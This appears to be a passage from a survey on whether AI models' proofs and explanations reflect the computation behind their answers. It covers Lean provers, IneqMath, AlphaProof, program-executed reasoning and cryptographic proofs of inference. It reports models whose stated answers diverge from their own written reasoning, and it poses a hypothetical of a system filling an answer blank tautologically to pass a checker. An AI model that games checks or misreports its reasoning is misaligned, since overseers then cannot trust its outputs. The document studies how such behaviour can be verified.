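If someone other than the model has fixed the statement in advance, an added axiom is easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) ran this check on 635 published proofs by two specialized provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. All of them passed, with no leftover `sorry` and no unexpected axioms. Eleven of the Kimina proofs would fail a stricter check because they use `native_decide`, a command that makes Lean trust the result of compiled code.

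Checking for axioms wouldn't be enough for the logic problems, because every proof there needs them and someone has to compare them with the English premises. Translation can also be inaccurate in mathematical benchmarks. Yang and colleagues scored how well formal statements match the original problems and classified 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's test set as mismatched. Their score relies on text similarity, so it is much less certain than the check for axioms.

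They also found that the "released proofs" of another system, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of every proof, so there were no proofs to audit.

### Right answers with flawed derivations

In 2025, many models could find right answers in mathematics without being able to justify them. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) tested 29 models on IneqMath, a set of 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems. The models wrote their derivations in ordinary language, which other language models checked without a proof assistant. One judged the answer, and four looked for typical flaws: generalizing from examples, skipping steps, rounding and miscalculating. The judges mostly agreed with human graders, although the one for miscalculation was less reliable.

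Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions combined a right answer with a derivation that passed every judge. The IneqMath leaderboard shows that some later models did much better:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound derivation | Sound derivations among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
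| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.0% | 9.5% | 13% |
| o3 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% |

GPT-5 had the highest score for complete solutions. As of February 2026, the leaderboard listed no model newer than August 2025, so it can't show how large the gap is for current models. It does show that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they justify their answers, since Grok 4 found more right answers than GPT-5 but supported far fewer of them.

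A flawed derivation may still be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose the problem is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Setting a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C can't be larger than 2. A model that stops there and answers 2 is right, but it hasn't shown that the inequality holds with C = 2 for all positive a and b. It could show this by starting from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

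The judge that checks for generalizing from examples flagged 76% of Grok 3 mini's solutions. Some of these solutions may accurately describe how the model found its answer. As with the GCD sieve, requiring a valid proof could replace such a description with an argument that leaves this out.

### Equivalent versions of a theorem

Researchers can also study how a prover works by changing a theorem's form without changing its meaning. Let s(T) be the probability that the prover proves statement T in one attempt. If the prover worked only from the mathematical content, then

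s(T) = s(T′)

would hold for any two equivalent statements T and T′.

In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 488 problems in miniF2F. They rewrote each problem in 5 to 15 ways, for example by reordering terms or applying a simple algebraic step. They used Lean to certify that each version was equivalent to the original, and removed any that changed the mathematical content. Their main tests used three provers that write a whole proof at once, without a long reasoning trace. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved within eight attempts for each half of miniF2F.

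| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, rewritten | Test, original | Test, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 78.4 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 |

All three provers did worse on rewritten theorems. This may be because rewritten theorems are slightly harder, since the prover may first have to undo the rewriting. But rewriting sometimes helped a great deal. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at some original statements, then succeeded in 8 or even all of 16 attempts at a rewritten version.

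Familiarity with the validation problems probably explains part of the average drop. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost 7.3 points on the validation half, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, and 2.0 on the test half. Olejniczak and colleagues conclude that the prover depends on surface features of the validation problems.

This sensitivity also suggests that dividing the attempts among several versions of a theorem could produce more proofs without retraining the model. Suppose a prover never succeeds on one version and succeeds half the time on another. Eight attempts at one version, chosen at random, have about a 50% chance of producing a proof, while four attempts at each version have a chance of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The gain in the experiments was smaller. With 64 attempts on the test half, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 66.8% of the theorems from the original statements and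 68.8% when the researchers divided the attempts among eight rewritten versions.

The results show that how a prover reaches a proof depends partly on how the statement is written. The prover may match the statement to a familiar pattern and write the kind of proof that usually goes with it. The proof could still be faithful to the prover's computation, because the prover may have used the pattern to find each step. But a valid proof doesn't reveal this dependence, and swapping two terms in the theorem might make the same prover fail.

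### Theorems with random names

In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) changed the names in a theory but kept its logical structure. Li started with the Natural Number Game, a set of 68 Lean problems that build up arithmetic from basic axioms. Names such as `add` and `succ` (for "successor") help a model use facts it has already learned about numbers. Li replaced characters in these names at random, in steps from the original names to complete gibberish. Five models attempted every theorem five times at each step.

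GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became significantly less accurate. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant change, and Li concludes that they can reason from logical structure alone. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5. Differences as large as GPT-5's would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the names had no effect, so an effect is still plausible.

The models might also have recognized ordinary arithmetic from the form of the axioms and used prior knowledge of it. Li reports that no model's output mentions this, but a model could do it without writing it down.

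All five models took longer when the names were random. Li attributes the delay to a more intensive search for a proof. But Li measured the time until the reply arrived, and random strings usually break into more tokens than ordinary words, so the models might have been slower even if they had reasoned in the same way.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 handled random names but did worse on rewritten theorems, so it may rely more on the form of a statement than on the names of its terms. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different problems.

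### How AlphaProof found its answers

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A network with 3 billion weights receives the current state of a proof in Lean, which consists of the available facts and what remains to be proved. It suggests tactics and estimates how difficult the rest of the proof will be. Search software tries the tactics in Lean, passes the new states back to the network, and concentrates on the most promising branches. A finished proof consists of the tactics along a successful branch, or along several branches if the problem splits into parts.

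The system therefore discovered its proofs by searching in formal language, as Wieser (2024) confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, an online discussion among Lean users. The proofs also look like products of a search. Floris van Doorn pointed out in the same discussion that one of them begins with induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The whole argument takes place in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Someone writing up an argument they already had would leave out the induction. Human experts added the explanatory comments in the published proofs.

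AlphaProof's certificates record steps the system took but omit the dead ends. They don't show why the network suggested a particular tactic.

A prover that works from Lean's proof state also depends less on how a statement is worded. Olejniczak and colleagues point out that if a tactic turns one statement into another, such a prover continues exactly as if it had started from the second. With a limited search budget, it can still prove one statement and fail on the other.

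The three problems that AlphaProof solved also asked for an answer. One was to find all real numbers α for which

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. If the Lean statement had already contained this answer, AlphaProof would only have had to prove it. Wieser confirmed that the statement had a blank in its place, with safeguards to stop AlphaProof from filling it with something that changed what kind of equation it was.

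Google DeepMind (2024) describes AlphaProof as generating candidate solutions and then trying to prove or disprove them in Lean. For example, the candidate "all integers" fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The proof doesn't produce the candidate, but it determines which candidate the system reports. AlphaProof's answer therefore depends on the checker, even if the computation that suggested the answer had nothing to do with the proof.

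A system could fill the blank with "the set of all α that satisfy the condition", and Lean would accept the resulting equation because both sides are the same. A person or an additional rule therefore has to decide what counts as an answer.

Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslations did little harm during this training because a mistranslated problem was still a usable exercise. At the olympiad, where a mistranslation would have mattered, human experts translated the problems.

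A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a Gemini model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 35 of 42 points, within the 4.5-hour time limit. The model worked entirely in natural language instead of writing formal proofs. Since models can now find difficult proofs in prose, a Lean proof may be a translation of an argument the model had already found.

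### Lean versions of results from 2026

The same question arises for famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about what a computer can calculate with a limited number of additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs have Lean versions. OpenAI also has a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

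These theorems are proved, whichever version came first. But a Lean version alone doesn't show whether the agents discovered the argument in Lean, as AlphaProof did, or translated it afterward. Researchers would need the run records to see whether the first complete argument was in prose or in code.

In a case between the two, an agent might draft an argument in prose, discover a gap when Lean rejects a step, and change the argument to fix it. The original idea would then come from informal reasoning, but the requirement for a formal proof would have changed the final argument.

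## Systems built to tie the justification to the computation

If an agent writes a Lean proof after working out an argument, the proof has no influence on that argument. Developers who want a closer link between the justification and the computation can build it into the system instead of relying on training to produce it. They can run the justification to get the answer, force the network to compute through states with fixed meanings, or certify the computation itself.

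### Getting the answer by running the justification

The simplest way to make an answer depend on its justification is to have other software, instead of the model, compute the answer from the justification. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate each question into a program, then ran the program. Suppose a parking lot has 3 cars and 2 more arrive. The model writes Python code that sets one variable to 3 and another to 2 and adds them, and the Python interpreter returns 5. Other tasks use a logic engine or a planner instead of Python.

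The guarantee is that the answer comes from the interpreter running the model's program, so the model can't supply a different answer separately. The guarantee doesn't cover how the model chose the program, a stage that Lyu and colleagues call "still opaque". A model that recognizes the answer 5 could write a program that just prints 5, or choose steps that lead to 5.

Their results suggest that the model didn't usually fit its program to an answer it already had. The model, OpenAI's Codex, solved 19.6% of grade-school word problems when it answered immediately and 72.3% when the interpreter ran its programs. So on at least half of the problems, it can't have started from an answer it could already state. It couldn't run the programs itself either. Accuracy fell by about 51 points when Codex wrote a program and then gave the answer without the interpreter. Current models solve much harder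 problems without written steps, so the same argument wouldn't work for them.

A program can also rest on facts that the model recalls. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies both densities and the logic engine only compares them. On one set of general-knowledge questions, human raters found the reasoning fully correct for only two-thirds of the right answers. One program correctly answered a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great even though it listed Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan.

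*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and states that its reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition affects whether the answer is correct more than whether the justification is tied to the computation. If the problem is mistranslated, the solver still derives its answer strictly from the mistranslated version, just as Lean does when someone types 195 instead of 159.

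### When the model states the answer itself

The link between the justification and the answer weakens when the model itself takes the last step. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four tasks where a fixed rule turns a written structure into a decision. In one task, the model marks the items on a grading checklist as true or false and then gives the total score. The researchers changed an item and asked for the score again.

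On three of the four tasks, the share of decisions that matched the structure fell by an average of 18 to 23 points when decisions also had to match it after the edit. The largest drop occurred when Qwen3-235B had to trace a short program and predict its output. Its predictions agreed with its traces 74% of the time, but only 16% of the time both before and after an edit. The model still had access to the program, so it could recompute the output, much as GPT-OSS-20B did when Kang and colleagues altered its sums.

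Most of the gap disappeared when a tool calculated the decision and the model only had to copy the edited checklist into the tool call. This setup is useful to a teacher who wants to correct a grade, but it doesn't show what the model's own decisions depended on.

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to write a graph of numbers and operations, which a program then runs. They had GPT-4o write the example graphs for arithmetic and rejected any that ended in a bare number, so that no example could just contain its answer, though a graph ending in 5 + 0 would still pass. In a separate test, the models also stated their own answer and received a reward when it agreed with the graph.

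One set of problems redefines the arithmetic symbols. If a + b means a + b − 2, the graph for the parking lot is still 3 + 2, but the answer is 3. On these problems, running Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer 44.29% of the time, while its stated answers were right 0.20% of the time. The stated answers matched the answers to the original problems 42.0% of the time.

Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model takes its answer from a separate, memorized pathway. The model may have memorized the answers, since the original problems are widely available, but it could also have applied ordinary addition to the numbers in its own graph. Ordinary addition would also give 5 for the parking lot problem, and would explain why the two percentages are so close. Their test with edited graphs can't separate these explanations, because it counts only answers that follow the new definitions. Changing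 the 3 in the graph to a 4 would help separate them, since a rise in the stated answer from 5 to 6 would show that the model was using the graph.

When the symbols keep their usual meaning, the models' stated answers followed the graph both before and after an edit in 48% of cases on iGSM and 40% on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning with a reward for agreement had raised these figures from 44% and 21%.

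The format can also lower accuracy. On competition mathematics, the graph models averaged 19%, against 61% for the same models trained to reason freely. Senatorov and colleagues attribute part of the difference to memorized solutions that models can use only in free text, but they acknowledge that many problems don't fit naturally into a graph.

### Planning a proof without writing it

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applies the same division of labor to Lean proofs. Its language model has only 135 million weights and never writes Lean. At each step, the model chooses one of 194 operations and its arguments, and an exact arithmetic engine carries out the step and returns the result. When the plan is complete, a compiler uses fixed templates to turn it into a proof.

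One of their problems is to prove that

v² + y² + 2u² + 2w² + 2x² + z² − 2vy + 4v − 4y − 12u − 4w − 8x − 4z + 57 ≥ −7.

The model's plan removes one square at a time. After five steps, the engine has rewritten the inequality as

(−v + y − 2)² + 2(w − 1)² + 2(u − 3)² + (z − 2)² + 2(x − 2)² + 28 ≥ 0.

For each square, the compiler writes a line of Lean stating that the square can't be negative. It adds a line for the 28, then calls a tactic that combines the lines. Every number in the proof comes from the engine.

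SCOPE proved 191 of 218 test problems. An earlier version, in which the model planned and also wrote the proof text, proved none, although 117 of its plans were right. The plans failed to become proofs because of the numbers. If a proof contains k integers that all have to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a valid proof is

pᵏ.

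On 20 problems like those in training, the model got about 79% of the integers right. The average proof contained about 15 integers, so the chance of getting them all right was roughly 3%. One of the 20 proofs passed. On the problems about sums of squares, which made up most of the 218 test problems, the model got only 9% of the integers right, so its chance of getting a whole proof right was practically zero.

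When Zhou and Li replaced the multiplier of a square, such as the 2 in 2(w − 1)², with another positive number, the proof remained valid in all 25 tests because Lean can rescale the line as needed. So a valid proof can contain numbers that differ from those in the calculation behind it.

With the compiler writing the text, the system initially proved 117 problems, and all 101 failures came from the last step of the plan. That step depends on what is left after the squares are removed, such as the 28 above, but the model was receiving the engine's results one step late. Supplying the current result raised the number of problems proved to 191. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the model bases its last step on the engine's calculation.

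Zhou and Li argue that the system isn't a black box, because anyone can read each decision and its probability. That makes errors easy to locate, but it doesn't explain the decisions. A neural network still chooses every operation, perhaps by working through the algebra or perhaps by recognizing a familiar type of problem.

The system also covers little of mathematics. It takes problems as structured data instead of English, and the test problems came from the researchers' own generators. They later extended it to Lean-Workbook, a public collection with 132,378 usable problems. The system certified 2,132 of them, partly from plans supplied by other software. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a general prover with 7 billion weights, proved only 18 of the 218 generated test problems, but it had to write out every number without an engine.

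### Forcing the computation through named states

Running a program fixes what happens after the model has written something. Belay built networks in which part of the internal computation is fixed too. They take four numbers from 0 to 15, called a, b, c and d, and compute

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16,
z₃ = (5·z₂ + d) mod 16,
y = z₃ mod 8,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. The part of the network that computes z₃ receives only z₂ and d, and the part that computes the answer y receives only z₃. The network therefore has no way around either state.

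For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), z₂ is 4, so z₃ is 21 mod 16, or 5, and the answer is 5 mod 8, or 5. Belay ran the same input again but replaced the 4 with 12. This made z₃ 61 mod 16, or 13, and the answer 13 mod 8, which is still 5. The second run reached the correct answer through a faulty step, since 1, 1 and 2 don't add up to 12, but someone who sees only the answer can't distinguish it from the first run.

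To tell the runs apart, software inside the system records each state as the network uses it and signs the record with a secret key. Another program checks the signature and then writes short reports on the calculation. When it chooses between interchangeable words, such as "here" and "now", it picks certain ones slightly more often depending on z₂, so a detector can recover z₂ from the pattern of words.

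Belay tested this on 128 pairs of runs, then on another 128 set aside before training. Every pair passed for both a simple network with 12,648 weights and a transformer with 546,088. In further tests on separately trained networks, changing z₂ changed the later results as predicted.

The results depend on trusting the recording software and its keys. A compromised recorder could sign a false state, and the wording would reproduce it. The network doesn't choose the words, so its own writing is no more informative than before. Belay acknowledges that a signed log stored next to the answer would be simpler and stronger evidence. The word pattern's advantage is that it stays with the text when someone copies it.

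Belay also taught the networks the correct values of z₂ and z₃ during training. In the transformer trained only on answers, even the best probe identified z₂ only 24% of the time, far too unreliable to sign. A developer who wants this guarantee therefore can't count on finding suitable states in an existing model. Even in the specially built networks, the guarantee starts at z₂, and how the network adds a, b and c is unknown.

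### Proving which model produced an output

Cryptography can remove the need to trust whoever runs the model. The company running it first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. With each output it then supplies a proof of a statement like this:

Running the model with the committed weights W on input x gives output y.

The proof can also keep the weights secret. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a proof as zero-knowledge if the checker learns only whether the claim is true.

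*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the computation separately, so many computers can work on the proof at once. The checker compares the committed weights with the announced model and accepts the proof only if every layer passes. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for networks up to 768 numbers wide, a small width by current standards.

Proving every operation is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, an older model with 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. With the paper's own method, the prover commits to all the activations in about 6 milliseconds, then discloses only those along a path through the network and the weights involved. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.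 It also covers only part of the computation, so a single check presumably gives less protection against cheating.

*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) is aimed at commercial services that answer many queries. It fixes the weights when the company publishes the model, before any proof begins. Each proof then uses fresh randomness to hide everything that depends on the weights, so the secrecy guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of proofs grows. It also saves work by checking a sample of the model's large matrix multiplications.

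None of these proofs explains the computation. Suppose one network finds GCDs with a sieve and another uses Euclid's algorithm. A company could commit to either network and prove that it gave 53 for 212 and 159. The proof would confirm billions of multiplications and additions without identifying any of the results as a remainder or a divisor. It also wouldn't establish that 53 is correct, because a company could produce an equally valid proof that a network answered 51. To establish correctness, the user still needs a certificate and a sound checker.

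According to Belay, proofs of execution don't distinguish runs of the same model that reach the same answer by different internal paths. That seems too strong for a proof that covers every operation. Such a proof would reject the run with the swapped state, since the network doesn't compute 12 from 1, 1 and 2. It would accept the natural run, but a user couldn't learn from it that the path was 4→5.

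### Proving accuracy from an understanding of the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned an explanation of a network into a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy whatever they attend to.

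A proof here is a calculation on the weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The table compares three of the 102 methods tried, with results averaged over the 151 networks.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
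| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof that runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof has to skip some inputs, so it needs a reason, based on the network's mechanism, why the network can't go wrong on them.

For example, attention takes a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. If the network is right when the smaller numbers are all the same, it is also right for a mixture of them. It is therefore right on (5, 63, 17, 20) if it is right on inputs such as (5, 63, 5, 20) and (17, 63, 17, 20). The shortest proofs also use the fact that small numbers get little attention. They group these numbers together and assume that the most harmful one is always present, which saves work but weakens the guarantee.

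Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof must use a worst-case bound, so a better explanation allows a higher guarantee for the same amount of work. Across their networks, Gross and colleagues found that the more closely a network's attention depended on size alone, the higher the accuracy they could prove with a given method. Compact proofs are unusual among certificates because they work only if their assumptions about how the network computes are true, whereas a certificate for the GCD is equally good however the model found the answer.

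Like a test score, though, the proof guarantees only average accuracy, not that any particular answer is right.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger networks is that small errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues could safely simplify the matrix that determines attention, because one pattern in it was about 620 times stronger than the next. But that matrix is the product of several others. When they simplified each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became useless, although the actual errors were tiny. In a network with dozens of layers, errors would accumulate over many more steps. No comparable proof appears to exist for a large language model.

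### Cost and scale

| Design | Scale of the demonstration | Cost | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program the model writes | Large language models | Very low, if the problem suits a program | Why the model wrote that program |
| SCOPE | 135 million weights | About half a second per problem, plus building the operations | Why the model chose each step |
| Computational provenance | 546,088 weights | A specially designed and trained network | How the network reaches the first named state |
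| Proofs of inference | 7 billion weights | Milliseconds to minutes per run | What the computation means |
| Compact proofs | About 8,300 weights | Little computing, but a detailed human analysis | Whether a particular answer is right |

The methods that work on large models reveal the least about what happens inside them, but they could be combined with the others. Suppose researchers showed that an activation in a GCD model always holds the last remainder in Euclid's algorithm, and that the model reads its answer from that activation. A cryptographic proof could then confirm that the activation was 53 in a given run, without disclosing the weights. The user would have the coefficients as a certificate for the answer, and separate evidence of how the model computed it. The cryptography for a small model already exists, so the harder part would be showing what the activation means.
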